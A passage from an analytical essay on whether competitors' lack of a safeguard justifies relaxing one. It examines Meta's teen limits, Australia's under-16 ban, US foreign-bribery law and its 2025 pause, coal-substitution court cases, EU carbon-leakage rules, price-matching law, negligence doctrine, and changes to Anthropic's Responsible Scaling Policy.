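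The settlement will also produce the evidence missing from Meta's letter. A judge approved it the day the parties filed it, and Meta has six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). If TikTok and YouTube still have no equivalent limits in early 2027, researchers can measure whether American teenagers who reach the two-hour limit on Instagram spend more time on those apps or stop using their phones.

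### Which common rules the companies supported

Meta was asking for common standards long before the settlement. The head of Instagram testified to the Senate in December 2021 that keeping young people safe was "not just about one company" and noted that more American teenagers used TikTok and YouTube. Meta (2023) supported "clear, consistent laws" for the whole industry. When the states sued in October 2023, a spokesman complained that the states should have worked with the industry on standards instead. These statements are consistent with a genuine dilemma, but Meta gave up nothing by making them.

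Companies' positions on specific bills are a better test. In January 2024 senators asked the heads of five companies whether they supported the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Snap and X supported it, while Meta and TikTok wanted changes first. Civil-liberties groups feared that the bill would lead platforms to remove lawful speech, so a company could honestly object to it. But Snap, which was smaller than Meta and competed for the same teenagers, was willing to accept the rule.

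Meta has more definitely supported a rule for other companies, which would require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. A family would have to prove a child's age only once, and every app could then apply the right protections. But most of the work would fall to Apple and Google, and Google owns YouTube, which competes with Meta. An app that knows a user is 14 could also still send notifications at midnight. Meta's support for this rule is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own feeds. Its agreement to such limits in the settlement is stronger evidence, although it agreed while four states were seeking about $200 billion from it in court.

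### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The companies opposed the law but mostly said they would obey it. Meta, TikTok and Snap also objected when the government planned to exempt YouTube, and the government dropped the exemption. Companies that wanted to protect teenagers but feared losing users to YouTube would want it covered, but so would companies that disliked the rule and didn't want a rival to escape it.

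The law has changed children's habits very little so far. Three months after it took effect, more than 8 in 10 Australian teenagers were still on social media, and most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, according to findings by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, with significant drops on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok (Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026)). Children can watch many videos without logging in, which may be why account ownership fell more than use. eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) reported in June that an early academic evaluation also found little effect.

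There is only weak evidence that children moved to services the law doesn't cover. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, but found no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. The Pinterest figure would be evidence of a move only if fewer children had used Pinterest before. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) describes a survey by Pureprofile, a market-research company, which found children switching to YouTube Kids and Discord. YouTube Kids is a version of YouTube made for young children, so those who switched to it didn't obviously move to something more harmful.

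These results can't yet show how many children would leave for other services under a well-enforced rule, because most never had to leave. The regulator blamed the platforms for failing to check ages effectively. Pureprofile found that only 31% of children had ever been asked for a face scan to check their age, and that close to half of those scanned had passed as older than 16. Age checks are difficult, and some of the failures may be unintentional. But a platform that checks carefully will lose children to one that doesn't, so an unenforced common rule leaves the careful company at the same disadvantage as before.

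## Bribery abroad: a unilateral US ban and the push to spread it

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, and no other major exporting country did the same for the next twenty years. Congress passed the ban, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, after the Watergate scandal exposed such payments and more than 400 corporations admitted making questionable or illegal ones. The Act also requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accounts and internal controls that would reveal a bribe. Since 1988 it has exempted "facilitating payments", which speed up a routine service that an official should provide anyway.

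American companies complained that their European and Japanese competitors could still pay bribes. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, points out that Germany and Britain allowed bribery abroad and let companies deduct the bribes from their taxable profits. The premise that rivals lacked the safeguard was therefore true, and anyone could check it by reading those countries' laws.

Congress had itself used competition as a reason for the ban. *Transparency and Business Advantage* (Rose-Ackerman and Hunt, 2012) quotes a 1977 House report, which warned that bribery "puts pressure on ethical enterprises to lower their standards or risk losing business". The Act relieved the pressure that came from other American companies by binding them all, but it did not relieve the pressure from abroad.

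### Whether American companies lost business

Congressional auditors surveyed a random sample of 250 of the thousand largest American industrial firms for *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* (1981). According to Rose-Ackerman and Hunt, 30% of those that replied said they had lost business because of the Act. The companies had a motive to complain, and the figure doesn't show how much business they lost.

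Economists then studied trade and investment records and reached different conclusions. Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, compared American industry's market share in countries where the Act was reportedly a serious obstacle with its share elsewhere, and found no difference. Paul Beck, Michael Maher and Adrian Tschoegl studied exports in 1991 and found that the Act had hurt them. Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, examined four measures of American business activity in bribe-prone countries and found a sharp fall after 1977. He concluded that the ban had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important in international business. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, interpreted most of this early research as showing that foreign firms took over much of the business the Americans gave up, which implies a high substitution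 rate.

Wei (1997) challenged Hines in *How Taxing is Corruption on International Investors?*, which compared investment from 14 countries in 45 others during 1990 and 1991. Corruption deterred investors generally, and a rise from Singapore's level to Mexico's reduced investment as much as adding about 21 percentage points to the tax rate. American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not necessarily more than investors from other rich countries did, even though only the Americans risked prison for paying a bribe. Wei found weak evidence that corruption deterred Japanese investors less.

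Hines's sample contained only American firms, which may not represent foreign investors in general, as Smarzynska and Wei (2002) note in *Corruption and Cross-Border Investment*. If corrupt countries became worse places to do business after 1977, American investment there would have fallen even without the Act. Wei could compare American investors with those from other countries, but only for a single period, long after the law changed. If Americans had invested more readily than others in corrupt countries before 1977, the ban could have reduced their investment and still left them looking average by 1990. Graham's method could also miss a loss, because bribes matter most for things like dams and weapons, and a country's total purchases from America might hardly change if a few such contracts went elsewhere.

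Some American companies seem to have lost contracts and investments in corrupt countries because of the ban, but nobody has established a large loss to American trade as a whole. That is enough to support the premise that keeping a safeguard competitors lack is a real competitive disadvantage, at least for the companies affected.

The country may have lost less than the companies did. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt argue that a firm that loses a corrupt contract can usually move its staff and money to another project. If the contract was for an oil field, the oil still reaches the world market, where Americans can buy it. The argument is weaker for a specialised firm whose few customers all expect bribes. Rose-Ackerman sat on the board of the American branch of Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, but the argument holds regardless.

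The public-interest version of the argument is weaker. Suppose an American engineering firm obeys the ban on bribery and loses a fifth of its contracts to competitors who pay bribes. If the firm would have bribed only to win those contracts, the ban leaves the number of corrupt deals unchanged, and if it would have bribed more widely, the ban reduces the number. The ban makes the host country worse off only if the competitors do more harm in some other way, for instance by building a worse bridge.

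### A ban that prosecutors rarely used

The government kept the Act but hardly enforced it. Brewster counts 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. She argues that officials deliberately brought few cases and settled them cheaply, which kept costs low for American companies and weakened campaigns for repeal.

Competition didn't lead the United States to repeal its ban during the twenty years it held out alone, but it seems to have led officials to leave the ban mostly unenforced. The early studies therefore measured the cost of a ban that companies had little reason to fear, and strict enforcement might have cost those companies more.

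Business never won repeal of the ban, despite a decade of pressure from otherwise powerful groups. Gutterman, in *Easier Done Than Said*, argues that the campaign failed because companies would have had to defend bribery in public. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt likewise think firms feared appearing to favour it. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, broke a norm they recognised without having to ask publicly for permission.

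### Making it a common rule

Successive presidents tried to get other countries to adopt the same ban, and Congress kept demanding a treaty. Some large companies, including General Electric, Boeing and Merck, decided that refusing to bribe was good business and wanted stricter enforcement at home and abroad. A firm in a genuine dilemma would also want stricter enforcement.

In December 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in February 1999. Each country that joins must make bribing foreign officials a crime, help the others with investigations and punish companies whose accounts hide bribes. By 2020 the convention covered all OECD members and eight other countries. A 2003 United Nations convention extended similar duties to many more.

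Brewster argues that the treaty would almost certainly not exist without the American law, which gave American companies and politicians a reason to keep asking for one. If so, repealing the law in the 1980s would have removed the main pressure for a common rule. One success doesn't prove that holding out usually works, and this one took two decades, but in this case a country kept its strict rule and its rivals tightened theirs, instead of each relaxing in response to the other.

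The convention's weak point is enforcement. A working group reviews each country's progress, but it has no official power to penalise a country that does nothing. Some countries have acted anyway. When the German company Siemens settled a huge bribery case in 2008, German authorities collected about $800 million, as much as the Americans did. Others have left the work to the United States, which can prosecute a foreign company that lists its shares in New York or does business in America. (Governments can also extend a rule to foreign rivals by charging for their goods at the border.)

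Christensen and colleagues count only 53 successful prosecutions under the Act from 1977 to 2004, almost none of them against foreign firms. In the following 15 years there were more than 300, over a third of them against foreign firms. Investment from OECD countries in highly corrupt countries then fell by about 2.9%, relative to the size of the investing economies. American investment fell no more than investment from other OECD countries. The drop was similar whether or not a company's own government enforced its ban, which suggests that American prosecutors were the main deterrent. Among companies based in other OECD countries, those subject to American law cut their capital spending in highly corrupt countries by about 16% more than those that were not.

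These results suggest that extending the rule to rivals removed most of the disadvantage among rich countries. Companies elsewhere could still have taken the business. Some non-OECD countries that already invested in corrupt places did invest more, but by much less than the OECD countries withdrew, so the substitution rate was well below one. The result was mixed for people in the corrupt countries, since less investment can mean fewer jobs as well as fewer bribes. That is a serious objection to strict enforcement, but it would apply equally if every country enforced the ban.

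It is less clear how much of the improvement the treaty caused. Brewster gives it the main credit, arguing that it made other governments accept American prosecutions of their companies and help to gather evidence. She cites more than 75 American investigations opened in 1998, but one of the articles she relies on for that figure dates from March 1997, nine months before the treaty was signed. Christensen and colleagues place the big increase around 2005 and also credit a 2002 law against accounting fraud, new kinds of settlement, and closer cooperation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

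The complaint about competitors continued after the situation that had justified it changed. By 2011 most large competitors of American companies were under a similar ban, but the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, was calling the Act a relic that hurt American companies. The Chamber said it supported the law's aims and wanted only amendments. Its complaint was reasonable to the extent that other countries enforced their bans less strictly, but the remedy for that is to press those countries to enforce them.

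### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to stop opening cases under the Act for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to review those already open. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he complained that prosecutors were punishing Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" and so harming the country's competitiveness and security. Years earlier, in a television interview, he had called the Act "a horrible law" because companies from every other country "do what they have to do".

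The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) states the first premise outright in its claim that the Act kept American companies from "practices common among international competitors". In 1980, German tax law would have been good evidence for this claim. By 2025, most of those competitors came from countries that had banned foreign bribery, so the claim needed evidence that they were bribing anyway and getting away with it, which neither document contains.

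The fact sheet's figures are all about American enforcement. Officials cited 26 actions in 2024 and an average of 36 a year over the previous decade as signs of excess. But the 2024 total was 28% below that average, and a large minority of recent cases were against foreign companies.

There was a better case for the pause. Companies from countries that have joined the OECD convention can still pay bribes, and China, whose companies compete for many of the mines and ports the order mentions, is not a party to it. A list of contracts that American bidders had lost to Chinese bribes would have supported the first two premises. The order's concern with national security could also support the third premise, if it matters more who controls a port than how they won it. Even so, these arguments would better justify an exception for particular industries and countries than a general pause.

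Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ended the pause on 9 June with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). He told prosecutors to favour cases that involve drug cartels, national security or harm to identifiable American companies, and to concentrate on individuals and serious bribery. He also told them to consider whether another country is willing and able to prosecute. By then the department had closed nearly half of its investigations under the Act, according to Skadden's *Deputy Attorney General Issues FCPA Guidelines Resuming Limited Enforcement* (2025).

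Blanche's memo contains better evidence about rivals than the order does, but that evidence supports more enforcement. In a footnote, he wrote that foreign companies had committed the most blatant bribery and that prosecutors had brought the most significant cases "overwhelmingly" against them. This supports the claim that some rivals bribe, but it also means the Act was one of the main tools for stopping them. The pause limited prosecutors' use of it against new foreign offenders as well as American ones.

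The memo also shows that milder remedies existed. Blanche reminded prosecutors that the Act already exempts facilitating payments, and that companies can defend reasonable business expenses and payments that the host country's written law allows. If prosecutors had been pursuing trivial cases, he could have told them to stop without a four-month pause. Trump's order also didn't make the return of full enforcement depend on rivals' behaviour, so it wasn't a conditional commitment.

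### Enforcement by late 2026

The ban remains law, and American enforcement has continued at a reduced level. In March, Nephew (2026) judged in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts had weakened enforcement. In July, an agricultural company agreed to pay $10 million and overhaul its compliance (Appel 2026, *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*). In October, a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft-maintenance firm, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials. His case is weak evidence of the government's current willingness to bring new ones, because prosecutors had announced the charges in 2013 and he was arrested in Panama only this May.

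On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under a newer law, the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). The law makes it a crime for foreign officials to demand bribes. It puts American companies at little disadvantage, since a company facing such a demand gains from having the official prosecuted, as Shleifer's distinction between the two kinds of bribery would suggest. But WilmerHale's lawyers warn that these cases could draw attention to the companies' own dealings with officials.

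Other countries have not obviously followed the United States in relaxing. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to keep fighting corruption even without American involvement, but also describes obstacles. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign-bribery investigations in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), and Britain is considering new incentives for people who report bribery. But bribery cases take years, so those ending now may have begun well before the pause. The number of new investigations these governments open over the next few years will be better evidence of whether the American retreat has spread.

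## How courts and regulators already test the claim

President Trump could pause enforcement of the bribery ban without proving that foreign rivals were paying bribes. Other areas of law are more demanding. Courts have examined the claim that if one company doesn't mine some coal, another will. The EU uses a formula to decide which industries a carbon price might drive abroad. American pricing law lets a seller match a rival's discount under certain conditions. In negligence law, a company can't excuse itself merely by showing that its whole industry was equally careless.

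### Coal that someone else would mine

The US Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to mining companies, had to compare the environmental effects of granting and refusing four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau concluded that refusing the leases wouldn't lower emissions, because power stations would get the same amount of coal elsewhere (a substitution rate of one). E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* calls this theory of "perfect substitution" a recurring argument of federal agencies.

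In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the Bureau's assumption that other mines would fully replace any coal left unmined. The Bureau had no evidence on how much coal other mines could produce, how quickly, or at what price. The assumption also contradicted basic economics, because the Bureau itself expected replacement coal to cost more, and power companies use less coal when its price rises. A government forecast that the Bureau relied on included a scenario in which coal was 52% more expensive than in the main forecast and the country used 16% less.

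Some algebra shows why replacement is normally partial. Suppose refusing a mine removes a small quantity *M* of coal from a market of size *Q*, and the price must rise by *x* per cent for supply to meet demand again. For each 1 per cent rise in price, other mines produce *a* per cent more and buyers purchase *b* per cent less. These two changes together must make up for the missing coal, so *M* = (*a* + *b*)*xQ*/100. The other mines supply *axQ*/100 of that, so the substitution rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

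The substitution rate is 100% only if buyers ignore the price, or if other mines can produce as much as anyone wants without charging more. The forecast suggests that *b* is roughly 16/52, or 0.3. If *a* is 1, the substitution rate is about 77%, so refusing 100 tonnes would leave about 23 tonnes unburned. The climate benefit would be smaller than 23 tonnes suggests, because some power companies would burn natural gas instead. For British bank lending, the substitution rate was about a third.

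Wyoming made a better argument than the Bureau. It said that equally cheap mines in the same coalfield would replace the coal, so the price would hardly change. In the formula, *a* would be very large. But the Bureau had never made this argument, and the mines at issue supplied about half of the coalfield's output. For the argument to hold, the other mines would have had to double production without their costs going up.

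The ruling did little to stop the mining. The Tenth Circuit told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. The law required the Bureau to study environmental harm honestly but still allowed it to choose the more harmful option afterward. The Supreme Court has since told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer more to agencies in such cases, so a similar challenge might be harder to win today.

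### When the miner has to prove it

A judge in Australia had more power, because he was deciding whether a mine should open at all. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig 21 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking near a country town in New South Wales. Its expert made the public-interest version of the argument. He said that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, companies would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that emissions could even rise, because environmental standards were stricter in Australia.

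In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales found that the company hadn't proved any of this. He wanted evidence about supply, demand and the price difference between its coal and the alternatives. He also thought that developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines of their own, which is the reverse of the fifth premise.

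Preston cited a 2018 ruling by a Dutch appeal court that rejected a similar argument. The Dutch government had said that deeper emission cuts would drive companies abroad, but it hadn't shown this. The court also observed that if a country could escape responsibility because others were doing nothing, every country could make the same argument.

Preston also argued, independently of the evidence, that a mine's unacceptable effects don't become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might have the same effects. This is persuasive as long as the other mine is hypothetical. If that mine were certain to open in place of the first and produce just as much coal, refusing the first would do nothing for the climate, and the refusal would need a different justification, perhaps one like Williams's.

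Preston's reasoning also has a gap. To show that mining wouldn't move abroad, he relied on the experts' agreement that other Australian mines could meet the demand. Their agreement undermines the claim that dirtier mines would replace this one, but it supports the simpler claim that someone else would supply the coal. The gap didn't affect the result, because Preston would have refused the mine solely because of its effects on the landscape and the town.

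In 2024 an English court ruled on a proposed coal mine at Whitehaven, whose developer said that each tonne it sold would keep a tonne of American coal in the ground. According to King & Spalding's *Following Finch, Planning Permission for Coal Mine Quashed*, the judge thought American companies would sell their coal elsewhere, including to China, so the mine would add to the world's supply. Jones Day's *UK Coal Mine Planning Consent Quashed* (2024) explains that the developer had failed to show a very high degree of substitution.

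### A decision that survived in court

Australia's environment minister had more success with the argument in 2023. An environmental group had asked her to take account of the climate damage from extending two coal mines, Mount Pleasant and Narrabri. She accepted the climate science. But she found that the group's information didn't demonstrate that the extensions would cause any net increase in global emissions. Even if they did, she said, the increase would be very small. The Mount Pleasant extension would account for about 0.042% of the world's annual emissions. (Glover's bandits could have said much the same about each bean.)

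The trial judge held that the law allowed the minister to consider what would happen without the mines. Environmental Justice Australia (2024), whose side lost, calls the minister's reasoning the "drug-dealers defence". The losing side appealed and lost again in the Federal Court of Australia's *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024), but for a different reason. The appeal judges didn't endorse the substitution argument, because they thought the minister had assumed the mines would go ahead and had asked only whether they would be a "substantial" cause of the damage. When the High Court of Australia (2024) refused to hear a further appeal, it noted that the lower court hadn't decided the main issue of principle.

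This case differs from the Gloucester case largely in who had to prove what. In both, nobody knew for certain how much coal other mines would supply. Preston expected the company to prove that other mines would replace its coal, so the uncertainty counted against the mine, whereas the minister expected the group's information to show that emissions would rise, which favoured the mines.

The Mount Pleasant extension also needed approval under state law, and on 7 October 2026 the High Court ruled by three votes to two that this approval was invalid. Almost all of the mine's emissions come from customers who burn the coal, mostly overseas. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* that the state's planning commission had failed to consider conditions that might reduce those emissions. Hilson (2026) points out in *A New Frontier for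 Project-Based Climate Litigation* that much of the ruling depends on the specific wording of a state law. The ruling bears mainly on the fourth premise, that no milder remedy would do, because it requires the commission to consider conditions before approving a project.

### The EU's list of industries that might leave

Factories and power stations in the EU must hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Manufacturers warned that this would push production to countries with no carbon price, which would move the emissions without reducing them. Economists call this carbon leakage. To prevent it, the EU gives free permits to the industries it lists as most at risk.

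For 2021 to 2030, an industry qualifies if

trade intensity × emissions intensity > 0.2.

Trade intensity is the industry's exports plus imports, divided by its turnover plus imports, counting only trade with countries outside the European Economic Area. Emissions intensity is the kilograms of carbon dioxide the industry emits per euro of gross value added, which is roughly its sales minus what it pays for materials and services. The figure includes emissions from generating the electricity the industry uses.

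An imaginary glass industry has a turnover of €8 billion, exports of €1 billion and competing imports of €2 billion. Its trade intensity is (1 + 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.3. If it emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and adds €2 billion of value, its emissions intensity is 1 kilogram per euro. The product of the two intensities is 0.3, so the industry is on the list. With emissions of 1.2 million tonnes, the product would be 0.18, which is too low to qualify automatically, but an industry above 0.15 can ask for a closer look at its profits, its markets and its ability to cut emissions.

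A listed factory gets enough free permits to cover what an efficient factory would emit. It still has a reason to pollute less, because it can sell any permits it doesn't need. The EU has therefore lowered the cost of the safeguard much more than it has weakened the safeguard.

The formula measures how exposed an industry is, but not whether any factory would leave. Suppose three factories each receive 50 free permits. The first would have stayed with 20, the second would have stayed with none, and the third is moving anyway. The EU has given away 150 permits when 20 would have had the same result.

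Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner looked for this kind of waste in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014). They used interviews in which managers at 761 manufacturers in six European countries described how carbon pricing would affect their decisions to close or move production, and how much free permits would change that. They found that the EU's method of allocating free permits substantially overcompensated firms for the risk that they would leave. The EU could have cut the total risk of job losses by more than half by giving the same total number of permits to the firms whose decisions the permits would affect most. Managers may have exaggerated the danger of closure, in which case the overcompensation was even larger.

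The four economists studied an older version of the test, under which an industry could qualify by trading heavily even if it emitted very little. The newer formula multiplies the trade and emissions figures, so an industry with almost no emissions now scores close to zero. It still does not distinguish between a factory that would be very expensive to move and one that could leave next year.

### Charging the rival too

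The EU is now replacing some of the free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. From 2026, it applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to the price of EU permits. The 2023 law that created the charge phases it in while phasing out free permits for the same goods by 2034.

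Suppose a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide costs €80, and making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes. Once the free permits are gone, a European steelmaker and an importer will each pay €160 per tonne of steel. If the foreign steelmaker has already paid a carbon price of €20 per tonne emitted, the importer subtracts €40 and pays €120. The foreign government could collect the whole €160 itself by charging the same carbon price as the EU, which gives it a reason to tighten its own rules.

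The charge makes it much harder to argue that European steelmakers need free permits to compete at home. It doesn't help them abroad, where they still compete with steel that carries no carbon price. Foreign companies can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing their emissions.

### Matching a rival's price

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 generally bars American companies from charging competing customers different prices for the same goods when this could harm competition. A seller accused of breaking the rule has a defence if it can prove that it offered the lower price "in good faith to meet an equally low price of a competitor".

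A seller who claims to have cut a price to match a competitor's must show more than sincerity. In *Federal Trade Commission v. A. E. Staley Manufacturing Co.* (1945), the Supreme Court rejected this defence from a glucose syrup maker that had relied on what salesmen and customers told it about rivals' discounts, without looking for evidence. The court asked for facts that would lead a "reasonable and prudent person" to believe that the lower price would match a competitor's. The defence therefore covers an honest mistake only if the seller took care to avoid it.

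The Supreme Court applied the test to a milk contract in *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). The supermarket chain A&P wanted a supplier of own-brand milk for its Chicago stores. Borden, a dairy company, offered a discount worth $410,000 a year. A&P then got a better offer from another dairy. It wouldn't reveal that offer, but it told Borden that its bid wasn't close and that an extra $50,000 would make little difference. Borden doubled its discount to $820,000.

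Borden's new offer was better than its rival's, but the court decided that Borden would still have had a valid defence. Borden had asked A&P for details, and it stood to lose one of its largest customers in the area just after building an expensive new plant. It also didn't know that it was beating the other bid, which mattered because a seller that knowingly goes below its rival's price isn't protected.

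Borden couldn't simply ask the other dairy what it had offered. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court had ruled that competitors who check prices with each other may be breaking the law against price-fixing, even if they only want to confirm that a discount is genuine. A seller therefore has to rely on second-hand evidence, such as a written offer or consistent reports from several customers, and a customer who bluffs can mislead it.

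In *Falls City Industries v. Vanco Beverage* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a seller may lower its price across a whole area if it reasonably believes that its rivals' low prices apply there. Under a similar rule for safeguards, if Brock tested its batteries for one week, Arden could cut its three-week wait to one week in the cities where Brock sells. Arden couldn't stop testing, and it would have to keep the three-week wait everywhere else.

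The defence has a serious flaw as a model for safety. Once Borden has cut its price, a third dairy can cite Borden's offer to justify its own cut, which is usually good for people who buy milk. If companies could match each other's safety cuts, each would be allowed to lower its standards to those of the worst company, and the tenants above the bicycle shop would bear the risk. The test covers the seller's lost business but not whether the public would be better off.

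### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving a storm warning by radio, but these two had no working radios. Their owner argued that tug companies didn't generally supply them.

Judge Learned Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals case. He wrote that an entire industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Some precautions, he wrote, are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug's crew pulling barges along an exposed coast badly needed to know about storms.

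The industry was less careless than the famous phrase suggests. The trial judge had found that nearly all coastal tugs carried radios, many of which belonged to the captains. Hand found no general custom because he counted only the sets that companies provided. The owner would probably have lost even if the industry's custom had set the legal standard.

Hand later put the idea into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *PL*, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a test costs Arden $2 per battery and prevents four fires per 100,000 batteries, and each fire would cause $100,000 of damage. The test prevents an average of $4 of damage per battery, so Arden should carry it out.

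Arden might reply that testing also costs it $3 a battery in lost profit as customers leave for Brock, which brings the burden to $5. If a court accepted that figure, Brock could make the same argument about Arden, and each company's negligence would excuse the other's. Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard, which gives a court a reason to leave out the $3. Most of that loss would disappear anyway once Brock also had to pay for the fires it causes.

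But a court usually rules only after someone has been hurt, when the missing precaution looks more obvious than it did before. Judges can also misjudge technical matters. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the supreme court of Washington state held that two eye doctors were negligent for not giving a young patient a simple test for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The disease affects about one person in 25,000 at that age. The test was cheap and harmless, but the court paid little attention to the cost of following up false alarms. American courts have mostly continued to let doctors' customary practice set the standard in medical cases, reasoning that doctors know more about medicine than judges do.

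### Who has to prove what

All four tests require more than a general complaint about competitors, but they differ in how they check it.

| Test | Who has to prove the claim | Evidence | How far a relaxation may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal substitution | The miner in the Gloucester and Whitehaven cases; in reviews of a government decision, the challenger must show an error | Supply, demand and price of the replacement coal | Approval of one project, sometimes with conditions |
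| Carbon-leakage list | Official statistics decide clear cases; industries near the threshold must make their own | Trade and emissions of a whole industry | Free permits, up to an efficient factory's emissions |
| Meeting competition | The seller | A rival's price, checked as far as the law allows | Matching the price without knowingly beating it |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | The injured party must show that the precaution was reasonable | Cost of the precaution and the harm it would prevent | None merely because rivals are careless |

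The burden of proof matters most when the facts about rivals are uncertain, as they usually are. The company can normally do the most to reduce that uncertainty, because it knows its own costs and hears from the customers who leave. If a regulator has to disprove the claim, the company gains by withholding that information.

A regulator is less likely to make unnecessary concessions when the evidence closely describes an actual rival and an actual loss. Borden had to point to one customer and one competing bid. The EU asked only for industry averages, and it gave permits to many firms that would have stayed without them. Averages are easier to collect and harder for a single company to manipulate, so they may be good enough when relaxing a commitment would do the public little harm, but they are a poor basis for dropping a safeguard that prevents deaths.

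The limits on relaxation also keep it in proportion to the competitive problem. A seller may match a rival's price, and a listed factory gets permits only up to an efficient factory's emissions. Neither limit guarantees that the public is better off, and courts ask directly whether a replacement would do as much harm only in the coal cases. None of the four tests reliably detects a pretext either. The pricing defence comes closest because it requires good faith, but a seller who already wanted to favour a large customer could wait for a rival's low bid and then match it.

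## Artificial intelligence: safety policies that depend on competitors

Boeing made the competitive-necessity argument when it wanted relief from a particular rule. Several AI companies have instead written the argument into their safety policies in advance, so that they can lower a safeguard if rivals lack it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed record because it dates and explains each change to its policy.

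Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards, which implied that it would pause if they weren't ready, whatever its rivals were doing.

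### How the exception grew

The 2023 policy contained one narrow exception, which an ordinary commercial rival could not have triggered. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

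Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the company's promise but widened the exception to cover any other developer that passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case, so it might lower its requirements. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

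In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The two differ most for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even a leading state's hackers, or a malicious employee with full access, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings, but it does not promise that this work will achieve what it recommends.

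Four smaller revisions have followed, and none restored the old promise. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, dated 8 July, as current on 2 December. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom without a policy.

Some relaxations had justifications other than competition. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users.

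### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason, restated in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, those others "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the public-interest version of the argument, which counts the other good a company can do with its position.

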